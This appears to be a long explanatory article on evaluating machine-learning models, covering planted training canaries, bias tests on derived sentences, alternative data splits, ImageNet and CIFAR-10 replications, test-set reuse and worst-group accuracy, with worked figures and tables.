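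Proving even this weaker property is hard because the proof has to follow two inputs through the network at once. Earlier tools could handle about 15 internal units. Athavale and colleagues' tool handles up to 500 in a wide network, or six layers of 50, with as many as 561 input values. This is enough for some real systems, including a network that recognises human activities from wearable sensors, but the image classifiers in RobustBench are far too large. According to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), most verification research still considers robustness around individual reference inputs.

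### From 34 sentences to 2.3 million

Nearby sentences are also useful when a test set has too few examples to measure something. Zhang and colleagues used them to look for bias, by swapping words such as "he" and "she" and measuring how much the predicted probability of a positive review changed. If $g(x)$ is that probability, the bias for a word pair $p$ is the average difference over the sentences in and around the test set:

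$$B_p = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[g(x \oplus p) - g(x)\right].$$

A value near zero means no preference on average. Because the measure is a mean, it does not automatically increase with the number of sentences, unlike the second-order success rate.

Zhang and colleagues designed the experiment so that the bias would not show in the test set. They kept only sentences where the swap changed the probability by less than 0.005, which left 34 sentences across all the word pairs. They then replaced up to three words in each, which produced 2,317,635 sentences. On these, the model gave more positive predictions for most of the female words, as it had on the unfiltered test set. A second model, trained on data with male and female words swapped, showed less bias.

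The original measurement for "actor" and "actress" used only two sentences and wrongly suggested a slight preference for "actor". Averaging over 141,780 related sentences showed a preference for "actress", which brought the estimate into line with the wider data.

141,780 sentences derived from the same two are much less informative than 141,780 independent ones. They share most of their words and structure, and any peculiarity of the two originals is likely to appear throughout the collection. The average can be very precise for sentences of those two types and still be wrong for film reviews in general.

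A substituted word can also have other meanings. Replacing "gay" with "straight" made predictions more negative, and Zhang and colleagues traced this to the phrase "straight to video", a common insult in film reviews. The training data had 89 sentences containing "straight", and 71 of them were negative. The model had learned how reviewers use the word, but the test would have counted this as an attitude towards sexual orientation.

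### Planting false labels

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, take a different approach. They deliberately mislabel some training examples, which they call canaries, and test how firmly the trained model holds on to the false labels. For CIFAR-10 the steps are:

1. Train a reference network on the correct data.
2. Find training images that the reference network classifies correctly but that an attack could probably change. For each image, take the margin $m(x)$, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and estimate how low an attack could push it: $m(x) - \varepsilon\lVert\nabla m(x)\rVert_1$.
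3. Select the 500 images with the lowest estimates, which make up 1% of the training set, and replace each correct label with the runner-up class.
4. Train a new, defended network on the altered data.
5. Take the canaries that the new network assigns to their false class, and run a 20-step PGD attack that tries to make it return the true label. Jung and Szyller call a success a recovery.

The audit covered five defences, with 1% canaries (training images given false labels). With adversarial training by the method of Mądry's group, the network learned the false label for 337 canaries (67.40%). The attack recovered the true label for 307 of those (91.10%) within the usual radius of 8/255. An ordinary attack succeeded on only 36.82% of correctly classified test images.

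| Defence | Ordinary attack success | Canaries that learned the false label | True label recovered among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Mądry's group | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART, a variant of adversarial training | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES, another variant | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |
| Randomized smoothing | 8.25% | 46.80% | 26.92% |
| Training with interval bounds | 15.25% | 32.80% | 31.71% |

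The planted labels had little effect on the standard scores. For Mądry's method, robust accuracy rose from 49.43% without canaries to 51.31% with them, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 84.22% to 81.16%.

Canaries also had much smaller certified radii than regular images. The mean radius was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for regular images under randomized smoothing, and 0.0090 and 0.0459 (about 2 and 12 levels) under interval bounds. About 4.6% of the canaries in the interval-bound audit had a radius of zero, so the method guaranteed nothing around them. No attack recovered a true label inside a positive certified radius, so the audit did not break any certificate.

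### What a planted label shows about natural inputs

The two attacks do different things, so the gap between 91.10% and 36.82% is not good evidence of a large hidden weakness. The ordinary attack makes the network misclassify an image it gets right, whereas the recovery attack makes it correctly classify an image it gets wrong. A small perturbation is often enough for recovery, which is unsurprising because the image still looks like its true class and the network has learned that class from thousands of correctly labelled training images. Likewise, if the network has learned a canary's false label, a small certified radius around that canary means that the network is guaranteed to keep giving the *wrong* answer only over a small region.

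The images differ too, because Jung and Szyller chose canaries on which the reference network was easy to fool and compared them with ordinary test images. The canaries would probably give a higher success rate even with correct labels.

A control experiment shows that planting contributes little to the recovery rate. Jung and Szyller matched each canary with a training image of the same class and similar fragility, and left that image's label unchanged. The network still assigned 119 of these 500 images to the runner-up class. The attack recovered the true label for 118 of the 119 (99.16%), and needed smaller perturbations on average than for the canaries (2.82/255 compared with 3.87/255). Easily recovered errors therefore exist without planted labels, although planting made them more common (67.40% of the images instead of 23.80%).

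The control would have been more informative if it had also covered the matched images that the network classified correctly. Comparing the share of those images that an ordinary attack could break with 36.82% would show how much weaker the network is on the images the selection rule picks out, with no false labels involved.

Another experiment varied how many copies of each canary went into the training set. With one copy, the network learned the false label for 25.0% of the canaries, and the attack recovered 65.60% of those. With ten copies, the network learned 60.2% of the false labels, but the recovery rate fell to 35.88%. A network that has learned a false label more thoroughly therefore does better in the audit, whereas a measure of reliability should rate it worse. In the one-copy experiment, the recovery rate for images selected by the same rule but never planted was 65.96%, almost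 the same as for the canaries. The rates in this experiment are far below the 67.40% and 91.10% of the main one, although the defence and the selection rule were the same, and it is unclear why.

The idea of planting examples comes from research on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any single training record can affect a trained model. The guarantee applies to every possible record, including a strange one that an auditor invents, so a planted record that affects the model too much shows that the guarantee does not hold. Claims about robust accuracy cover only one model and inputs from a stated source, so a high recovery rate on mislabelled images does not contradict them. Jung and Szyller accept that a single failure cannot refute an empirical robustness score, and that their audit is not meant to describe the average input.

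The audit gives some information about data sets with accidental labelling errors, since planted false labels imitate them fairly well. It suggests that adversarially trained networks often learn such errors so shallowly that a small change to the image restores the right answer. For correctly labelled inputs, the selection rule is probably more useful than the false labels. Its fragility estimates had correlations of about 0.90 between reference networks trained from different random seeds. An evaluator could use the same rule to find fragile images in a large collection, check their labels and attack them without planting false ones.

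## New splits and new samples of the data

Worst-case accuracy depends on which examples are in the test set. An evaluator can check how much this matters by dividing the same data into different training, dev and test sets (a new split) or by collecting new data. Most of the evidence here concerns average accuracy, which is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

### Rankings that change between splits

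Part-of-speech taggers label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Researchers usually compare English taggers on one fixed split of the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal articles. They train on sections 0 to 18, tune on 19 to 21 and test on 22 to 24. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, checked whether the taggers' rankings on this split hold on others.

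They got six published taggers to run, and the taggers' ranking on the standard split matched the published one. They then shuffled the sentences and split them at random twenty times, with 80% for training and 10% each for the dev and test sets. To compare two taggers, they looked only at the words that one tagger got right and the other got wrong. Two equally good taggers should each be right on about half of these words. Because they ran twenty tests per pair, they required stronger evidence in each test.

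They also repeated the experiment on OntoNotes, which contains many of the same articles with new labels from a single annotator. The table shows how often the second tagger in each pair was significantly better than the first.

| Pair | Penn Treebank, out of 20 splits | OntoNotes, out of 20 splits |
|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 20 | 20 |
| Collins, LAPOS | 20 | 7 |
| LAPOS, Stanford | 1 | 0 |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 19 | 20 |
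| NLP4J, Flair | 20 | 20 |

The ranking mostly held on the random splits, except for the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS. On the standard split, Stanford had scored 97.35% and LAPOS 97.22%, a statistically significant difference. Gorman and Bedrick conclude that a lead like this is overfitted to the standard split. The Penn Treebank results support that only weakly, since Stanford scored lower than LAPOS in two of the twenty random splits, and a small but real lead could easily fail the stricter significance test. The OntoNotes results are more convincing, because Stanford scored lower in 14 of the 20.

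Scores were also slightly higher on random splits, probably because shuffling puts sentences from the same article into both the training and the test set. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" appears fifteen times in a single training article and only once in the test set. After shuffling, a tagger would probably be trained on some sentences from that article and tested on others. Van der Goot (2021), in *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, objects that this makes scores unrealistically high, since in practice a tagger is usually applied to articles that were not in its training data.

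### Seven language tasks

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, compared four kinds of split with new data:

- A **standard split** is the one published with the data set, often based on the order in which the texts appeared.
- A **random split** assigns examples by chance.
- A **heuristic split** follows a rule. Theirs put the longest sentences, about 10% of the data, into the test set, so every test sentence was longer than any the model had trained on.
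- An **adversarial split** makes the test set as unlike the training set as possible. There is no attacker, and the choice of examples does not depend on the model.

All of these splits rearrange the same examples. A new sample adds examples from outside the original collection, such as articles from another news agency or tweets from a later day.

For the adversarial splits, they measured how different two sets are by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that one set's examples must move to turn it into the other. For two sets of $n$ examples each,

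$$W = \min_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\left(x_i, x'_{\pi(i)}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two examples and $\pi$ is a way of pairing the sets. If one set has sentences of 10 and 20 words and the other has sentences of 12 and 26, the cheapest pairing moves them by 2 and 6 words, so the distance is 4. When the sets differ in size, the general definition lets an example's weight be divided among several partners.

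Finding the split with the largest distance is NP-hard. Even choosing 10 test sentences from 100 allows about 17 trillion possibilities. Søgaard and colleagues therefore use an approximation:

1. Build an index of the distances between individual examples.
2. Pick one example at random as a centre.
3. Put its $k$ nearest neighbours into the test set.
4. Train on everything else and test.
5. Repeat with other centres and average the results over five runs.

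This split makes the test set a tight cluster and removes everything close to it from the training data. But the cluster's centre is chosen at random, so some clusters may be easy, and the average result over five clusters is higher than the result on the worst one.

Because the baseline for guessing differs from one test set to another, they report error reductions. If a model's score is $p_s$ and the baseline's is $p_b$, the error reduction is

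$$r = \frac{p_s - p_b}{1 - p_b}.$$

A value of 1 means no errors, and 0 means no improvement on the baseline. The baseline guesses at random, except in headline generation, where it copies the article's first sentence. For quality estimation, which predicts how much effort it would take to correct a translation, the table instead gives prediction errors, so lower is better.

| Task | Standard | Random | Longest sentences | Adversarial | New sample |
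|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word classification | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline generation | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Quality estimation (error) | 0.502 | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |
| Emoji prediction | – | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
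| News classification | – | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks. The gap was largest for detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. If guessing is right half the time, the error reductions for this task correspond to accuracies of 90% on random splits, 85% on adversarial splits and 73% on new samples.

Models performed better on the adversarial split than on the new sample in four of the seven tasks: tagging, swapped words, quality estimation and news classification. In these four tasks, even the harder of the adversarial and sentence-length splits overestimated performance on the new sample. In the other three, the adversarial split was harder than the new sample.

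Even an extreme split can be too easy, because it contains only examples already in the collection. Søgaard and colleagues take their results as evidence against the covariate shift assumption, which treats new data as a reweighting of the old data. Giving more weight to long or unusual sentences doesn't help if the new sample contains words, names and styles that the collection lacks. News headlines, for instance, gradually switched from "U.S." to "US".

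Such changes over time can substantially reduce performance. Søgaard and colleagues trained the same headline generator on data from different years and tested it on headlines from 2004. It scored 0.208 on ROUGE-2, which measures shared word pairs, when trained on data from 1999 to 2003, and 0.161 when trained on data from 1994 to 1998. Copying the first sentence scored 0.110, so using the older data removed nearly half of the model's advantage over copying.

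Adversarial splits came closest to the new samples overall, with a mean squared gap of just over 0.01, compared with about 0.03 for random splits and 0.015 for the sentence-length splits. The paper lists 0.179 for standard splits, but that appears to be the mean absolute gap. The mean squared gap calculated from the table is 0.050, over five tasks. The swapped-words task accounts for about three quarters of the adversarial splits' total squared gap, so the average is a poor guide to how close they came on a typical task.

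Whether a random-split score is optimistic depends on what it is supposed to predict. A random split gives a fair estimate of performance on more data from the same collection, but the new samples came from somewhat different sources. The tagger, for example, was trained on the Wall Street Journal and tested on articles from Xinhua, a Chinese news agency. Søgaard and colleagues reply that users would expect a tagger to handle both. They also found that a simple classifier could tell the Penn Treebank's dev and test sections apart with 64% accuracy, and its dev section from the Xinhua articles with 69%, so the Xinhua articles were only slightly more distinctive. They give no such figure for the book texts used in the swapped-word task, where the drop was largest.

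The new sample also changed which tagger scored higher. The original tagger had a final layer that evaluated a whole sequence of tags together. On random splits, removing this layer lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.952. On the Xinhua articles, the tagger without the layer scored 0.930, significantly better than the full version's 0.927. The layer may have learned sequences that are typical of the Wall Street Journal.

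Søgaard and colleagues therefore recommend several independent test sets, which allow significance tests across data sets and show whether an improvement holds outside one source. When collecting more data isn't possible, they recommend several biased splits, which can at least show which properties of the data make a model fail. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, a 2026 review by Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, concludes that no kind of split is right for every purpose.

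### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Image classifiers kept their ranking much better. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the dataset came from. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

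| Model | Data set | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment PyramidNet | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | ImageNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

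Recht and colleagues split each drop in accuracy into three parts: overfitting to the old test set through years of reuse, a difference between the old and new sources, and chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for at most about a point. Overfitting should have hurt later models more, because their developers had seen more results on the old test set. Yet a one-point gain on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one, and on ImageNet to about 1.1. They therefore attribute the drops mainly to the difference between sources, though they acknowledge that this comparison would not reveal overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

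They illustrate the pattern with a simple model in which each classifier $j$ has a skill $s_j$ and each image has a difficulty. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, accuracy is

$$\alpha_j = \Phi\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. Making the images harder raises $\mu$ and lowers every score. It cannot change the ranking, because accuracy still rises with skill.

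This closely fits the CIFAR-10 results. For each of the seven models in the paper's main table, $\Phi^{-1}$ of the accuracy is between 0.42 and 0.47 lower on the new images than on the old ones. The best models lose fewer percentage points, but this therefore does not show that they handle the new images better. The top model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features model's error rate almost doubled.

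Robustness to small pixel changes did not help a CIFAR-10 model on newly collected test images. Recht and colleagues tested a standard model trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and its accuracies on the original and new test sets lay almost exactly on the line formed by the other models.

### Harder images

Much of ImageNet's drop came from how Recht and colleagues chose the new photographs. At least ten online workers judged whether each candidate photograph showed the intended object, and the share who said yes is the photograph's selection frequency. Recht and colleagues made three test sets from the same candidates. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set that matched the selection frequencies of the original images, and by 3.2 points on the set that required a frequency of at least 0.7. It rose by 2.1 points on the set of photographs with the highest frequencies. Accuracy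 therefore differed by about 14 points across the three sets, although all of them contained correctly labelled photographs from the same website.

Even the matched set was harder than the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explain why with two piles of coins, one whose coins always land heads and one whose coins are fair. If you flip every coin ten times, a few fair coins will also land heads every time. They match the first pile on that measurement, but will land heads only about half the time in later flips. Likewise, some unclear Flickr photographs got high selection frequencies by luck. The original ImageNet images had already passed a filter for clarity, so their high selection frequencies were less likely to be luck.

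Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers and found average selection frequencies of 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. Other differences between the sources or overfitting to the old test set could account for the remaining gap.

### When rankings should hold

A new sample is likely to preserve a ranking if it repeats the original procedure and differs from the original sample mainly in difficulty. A ranking is also more likely to hold if the models differ a lot in accuracy. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy on the original images, so a test set would have to be very different to reorder most of them. The order did change near the top, where PNASNet and NASNet-A were only 0.4 points apart. LAPOS and the Stanford tagger were even closer,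 at 0.13 points apart.

A change in ranking is more likely when models rely on different cues and the new source affects one cue more than another. The tagger's extra layer raised its score by a full point on random splits but lowered it on Xinhua articles. That reversal could not happen if models differed only in overall skill and test sets only in overall difficulty. As Freiesleben and Zezulka note, some researchers respond to overused test sets by claiming only that the ranking is valid, not the scores. The ImageNet replication supports such claims when the differences between models are large and the new data are similar to the old, but the claims are much riskier when the differences are small or the data come from a new source.

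### Harder splits on demand

*Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) collects 31 splitting methods in one software library. Its demonstration uses a toy problem in which two classes of points form interlocking crescents. The same classifier scores 98% on a random split and between 59% and 91% on five adversarial splits. Removing one end of a crescent from the training data leaves the classifier with no information about the crescent's shape there.

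The drops on real data were also large. For text classification, adversarial splits lowered balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across classes, by up to 36.1 points. The method that produced the hardest split varied, so Larson and Shah recommend trying more than one. On a collection of scanned documents, two adversarial splits lowered the accuracy of a neural network that uses text, layout and images by 11.9 and 14.9 points.

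A test set can differ greatly from the training set without being harder. On the film-review data set SST-2, one method produced training and test sets that a classifier could tell apart almost perfectly, but accuracy did not fall. The training sentences averaged 7.2 words and the test sentences 15.3, but the model was about equally accurate on short and long sentences.

Larson and Shah compared their splits with random ones but did not check them against new samples. Their results show that a model can fail when parts of the data are missing from training, but not how large a drop in performance to expect in use. Søgaard and colleagues' results suggest that the actual drop could be larger or smaller than the one on Larson and Shah's splits.

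### Leaving out whole data sets

When an evaluator has data from several sources, training on all but one and testing on the one left out is a more realistic check. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) did this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful information or instructions hidden in an email to hijack an AI agent. The benchmark contained about 105,000 prompts from 18 data sets. Fomin trained a simple classifier on the internal values that the language model Llama-3.1-8B computes for each prompt.

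The metric was AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of malicious prompts caught against the share of harmless ones wrongly flagged. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Official test sets from the same sources | 0.997 |
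| Cross-validation, holding out a fifth of the prompts at a time | 0.996 |
| Each data set left out in turn | 0.912 |

The classifier put about 3 in 1,000 pairs in the wrong order on the official test sets, but 88 in 1,000 on data sets it had not been trained on. Cross-validation gave almost the same AUC as the official test sets, and it is the fairer comparison because only six data sets had official test sets. Three other language models had similar or larger drops, and the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four.

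Shortcuts are a likely explanation for the gap. Six data sets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier that recognised the source of a prompt could often label it correctly. A separate classifier identified the source with 96.6% accuracy. However, gaps also appeared on data sets with both kinds of prompt, including one that was half malicious, where accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Fomin identified 14 features of the model that seemed to act as shortcuts, but removing them barely changed the AUC, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap.

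Some of the drop may come from the scoring. The AUC of 0.912 pools results from separately trained classifiers, whose scores may not be on the same scale. A prompt could rank too low only because its classifier tends to give low scores.

The result also depends on which data sets are included. If several were built the same way, leaving one out is too easy a test. Results on the same left-out data set can also differ greatly between models. The classifier based on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of attacks on AI agents, while the one based on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

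The same approach works for other kinds of groups. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise holding out whatever will be new when the model is used, such as a patient or a hospital. In their constructed example, accuracy is 93.0% when every hospital contributes to both training and test data, and 76.7% when each hospital is left out in turn. The first figure is the relevant one if the model will be used only at the same hospitals, but it is badly misleading if the model will be sold to new ones.

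### Overused dev and test sets

New data also help because reusing a test set to choose the best of many models inflates the chosen model's score. Baygin and colleagues calculate the size of this bias in a simple case. If 50 models all have a true accuracy of 86%, and their results on 200 test examples are independent, the best is expected to score 91.2%. A larger test set reduces the bias, and with 10,000 examples the expected best score would be about 86.8%.

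Neural networks make this problem worse for dev sets. Developers usually train a network in many passes over the data, measure its dev set accuracy after each pass, and keep the best version. They then compare designs by their scores on the same dev set. Suppose two designs are equally good, but one has 100 passes to choose from and the other has 10. If luck shifted each score independently with a standard deviation of one point, the first design's best score would be about one point higher on average. Scores from successive passes are far from independent, so the real advantage would be smaller, but the comparison is still unfair.

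Van der Goot found signs that researchers had responded by comparing more models on the test set instead. In a sample of 100 papers from a leading language-processing conference in 2010, half had tested fewer than four new models on test data, compared with a quarter in a sample from 2020.

Van der Goot's solution is a fourth set, the tune set:

1. Fit the model to the training set.
2. Use the tune set to choose the best pass.
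3. Use the dev set to compare designs and study their errors.
4. Use the test set once, to confirm the final result.

The dev score is then a fair estimate for each design, because it wasn't used to choose the pass. If developers compare many designs, the winner's dev score is still too high, so they still need the test set. After choosing a design, they can make up for the smaller training set by adding the tune set to it for the final run.

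One experiment tested two parsers, programs that work out the grammar of sentences, on nine data sets each. Using a tune set often led to different settings but never to a significant difference in final accuracy, and it gave the higher score in 8 of the 18 cases. The evidence supports using a tune set to get more trustworthy dev scores, but gives no reason to expect a better model.

Reusing a test set could in theory distort scores much more than it does in practice. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) compares models chosen in advance with models designed in response to earlier scores. For $k$ models and $n$ test examples, the error in the scores grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ when the models are chosen in advance, and can reach the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$ when they are designed in response to earlier scores. With 100 models and 10,000 examples, these errors are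 about 2 and 10 percentage points, ignoring constant factors. The effect is smaller in practice partly because real models tend to make similar mistakes, so chance does less to inflate the score of whichever model is selected.

Another common explanation is that researchers mostly react to clear new records, and so learn little else about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports many criteria, because a model can then set a record in many ways. They attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of systems that chose at random between two models for each prompt, then combining the systems that received favourable feedback.

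In one version, the attacker learned only of new records for the overall score. In the other, the attacker saw a system's task scores whenever no earlier system had beaten it on every task. In 95% of trials of the second version, the final system ranked first on the reused data but not on fresh data. This happened in 49% of trials of the first version.

Using several test sets, as Søgaard and colleagues advise, creates this risk if developers see a separate score for each set and keep reusing the sets. Allouah and Duchi's attack was deliberate, and they leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. An evaluator can limit the risk by keeping some test sets private until the final comparison.

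## The worst group or the worst data set

An evaluator with several test sets, or one test set divided into groups, must decide how to combine the scores. Suppose there are $m$ sets and the model gets a share $a_j$ of the $n_j$ examples in set $j$ right. Three common summaries are

$$\text{pooled} = \frac{\sum_j n_j a_j}{\sum_j n_j}, \qquad \text{equal-weight} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j a_j, \qquad \text{lowest} = \min_j a_j.$$

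The pooled average weights every example equally, so large sets dominate it. The equal-weight average counts every set the same, regardless of size. The minimum is the accuracy on the worst set alone, whether the sets are named groups of examples (worst-group accuracy) or dev sets.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give a reason to use the minimum accuracy across groups. A model's overall accuracy is an average of its accuracies on the groups, weighted by their proportions. It therefore cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy for any mixture of the named groups, provided that the examples within each group don't change in kind.

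### A failing group behind a high average

Sagawa and colleagues built a data set called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. A network can therefore classify most training images correctly from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

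An ordinary network had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on its worst group. The average weighted the four groups as in the training set, so if the worst group was the one with 56 training images, its errors lowered the average by about half a percentage point.

Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with group training, which minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The strong penalty in the table discourages large weights and so keeps the network from fitting the training images perfectly.

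| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group, strong penalty, extra weight on small groups | 93.7% | 90.5% |

Average accuracy differs by less than four points, while worst-group accuracy ranges from 21.3% to 90.5%. The strong penalty matters because a network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, so group training has little left to reduce. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, group training without the strong penalty gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, the same as ordinary training.

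The same problem occurs with naturally collected data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten data sets with realistic distribution shifts. A model trained on one of them to recognise toxic online comments was right on 92.2% of comments overall but on only 56.0% in the worst group, where the groups depend on which demographics a comment mentions. Group training raised the worst-group accuracy to 70.0%.

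### New hospitals

A group may also be a source absent from the training data. Camelyon17, one of the WILDS data sets, contains small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, which stain and scan tissue differently. The model predicts whether the centre of each image contains a tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies a dev set and a fifth the test set.

Koh and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% on images from the fifth hospital. Group training didn't improve accuracy on the fifth hospital (68.4%), and neither did two methods designed to make networks rely on features that are stable across sources.

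*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (September 2026) reports a similar gap. A network with a 2016 design, trained from scratch on images from the same three hospitals, scored 96.6% on new images from those hospitals, 78.7% on the fourth hospital and 67.3% on the fifth. These scores show how much the choice of summary matters, but the network is a standard baseline, so they do not show how well the best current systems would do.

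| Sets included | Pooled | Equal-weight | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals, fourth and fifth | 76.3% | 80.9% | 67.3% |
| Fourth and fifth only | 70.6% | 73.0% | 67.3% |

The pooled figures are lower than the equal-weight ones because the fifth hospital has 85,054 images, more than the other two sets combined. Leaving out the familiar hospitals lowers both averages but not the minimum.

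### How low the lowest score falls by chance

The lowest score tends to be too low even if the model is equally good on every set. Take five sets of 100 examples each, with a true accuracy of 90% on all of them. Each measured score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03,$$

or three points. The lowest of five independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.16 standard errors below the mean, so the expected lowest score is about 86.5%. More sets increase the bias, and larger sets reduce it. These are the expected lowest scores when every true accuracy is 90%.

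| Examples per set | 2 sets | 5 sets | 10 sets | 20 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88.3% | 86.5% | 85.4% | 84.4% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| 10,000 | 89.8% | 89.7% | 89.5% | 89.4% |

The lowest measured score is never biased upwards, because it is at most the measured score on the truly worst set, which is right on average. If one set is clearly harder than the rest, the bias nearly disappears, because that set almost always scores lowest. With true accuracies of 90% on four sets and 80% on the fifth, the expected lowest score is about 79.9%.

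An ordinary confidence interval around the lowest score ignores the fact that the evaluator picked it for being low. With 100 examples and a true accuracy of 90%, an exact 95% interval for one set lies wholly below the true accuracy about 2% of the time. For the lowest-scoring of five such sets, this happens about 10% of the time. The evaluator can instead compute a 99% interval for each of the five sets. There is then at least a 95% probability that all five intervals contain their true accuracies, in which case the lowest true accuracy lies between the smallest lower limit and the smallest upper limit. If the lowest score is 87 out of 100, that range is roughly 76% to 93%, so 100 examples per set still leave an uncertainty of about 17 percentage points.

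These calculations assume that examples are independent, but Camelyon17's 455,954 images come from only 50 slides, about ten per hospital, and one oddly stained slide can cause errors on thousands of images. Treating the fifth hospital's images as independent gives a standard error below 0.2 points, which is far too small. Accuracy also varies between training runs. When Koh and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds, accuracy on the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

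WILDS treats each reviewer in its set of Amazon reviews as a separate source, and reports the accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers instead of the minimum. This was 53.8%, against an average of 71.9%. Chance affects a percentile less than a minimum, but it still has an effect. If 1,000 reviewers had written 100 reviews each, and the model had a true accuracy of 72% on every reviewer, the lowest score would be around 57% and the 10th percentile around 66%.

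### Difficulty and label errors

A set may also have the lowest score because its examples are hard or its labels are wrong. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting heads of wheat in photographs. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to tell apart, so a model might do worse on one of these regions even if all its training data came from there.

They kept the test images fixed and changed the training data to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. On wheat, a model scored 63.3% when its training data included some images from the test regions and 49.6% when it didn't, so the 13.7-point gap can't come from harder test images. They had no such comparison for Camelyon17 in their main results.

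Label errors have a simple effect on a yes/no task. If a share $\eta$ of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's own errors, a model with true accuracy $a$ will have a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\eta.$$

A model that classifies 95% of a data set correctly scores 86% if 10% of the labels are wrong. If it classifies 90% of another set correctly and 1% of those labels are wrong, it scores 89.2%. The evaluator would name the first set as the worst, although the model is more accurate on it.

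A chest X-ray competition shows how hard it can be to say which source is worst. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, asked teams to detect six findings for which their models had seen no labelled training examples. The internal test set had 305 images from the source of the training data, and the external set had 79 from another institution. The main score was mean average precision, the average over findings of a measure that is high when a model ranks images with the finding above those without it.

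| Team | Precision, internal | Precision, external | AUC, internal | AUC, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.436 | 0.514 | 0.767 | 0.840 |
| B | 0.272 | 0.385 | 0.647 | 0.629 |
| G | 0.241 | 0.258 | 0.560 | 0.525 |

All three teams had higher precision on the external set, so the internal set was the worst by that measure. The external set was the worst by AUC for two of the three teams.

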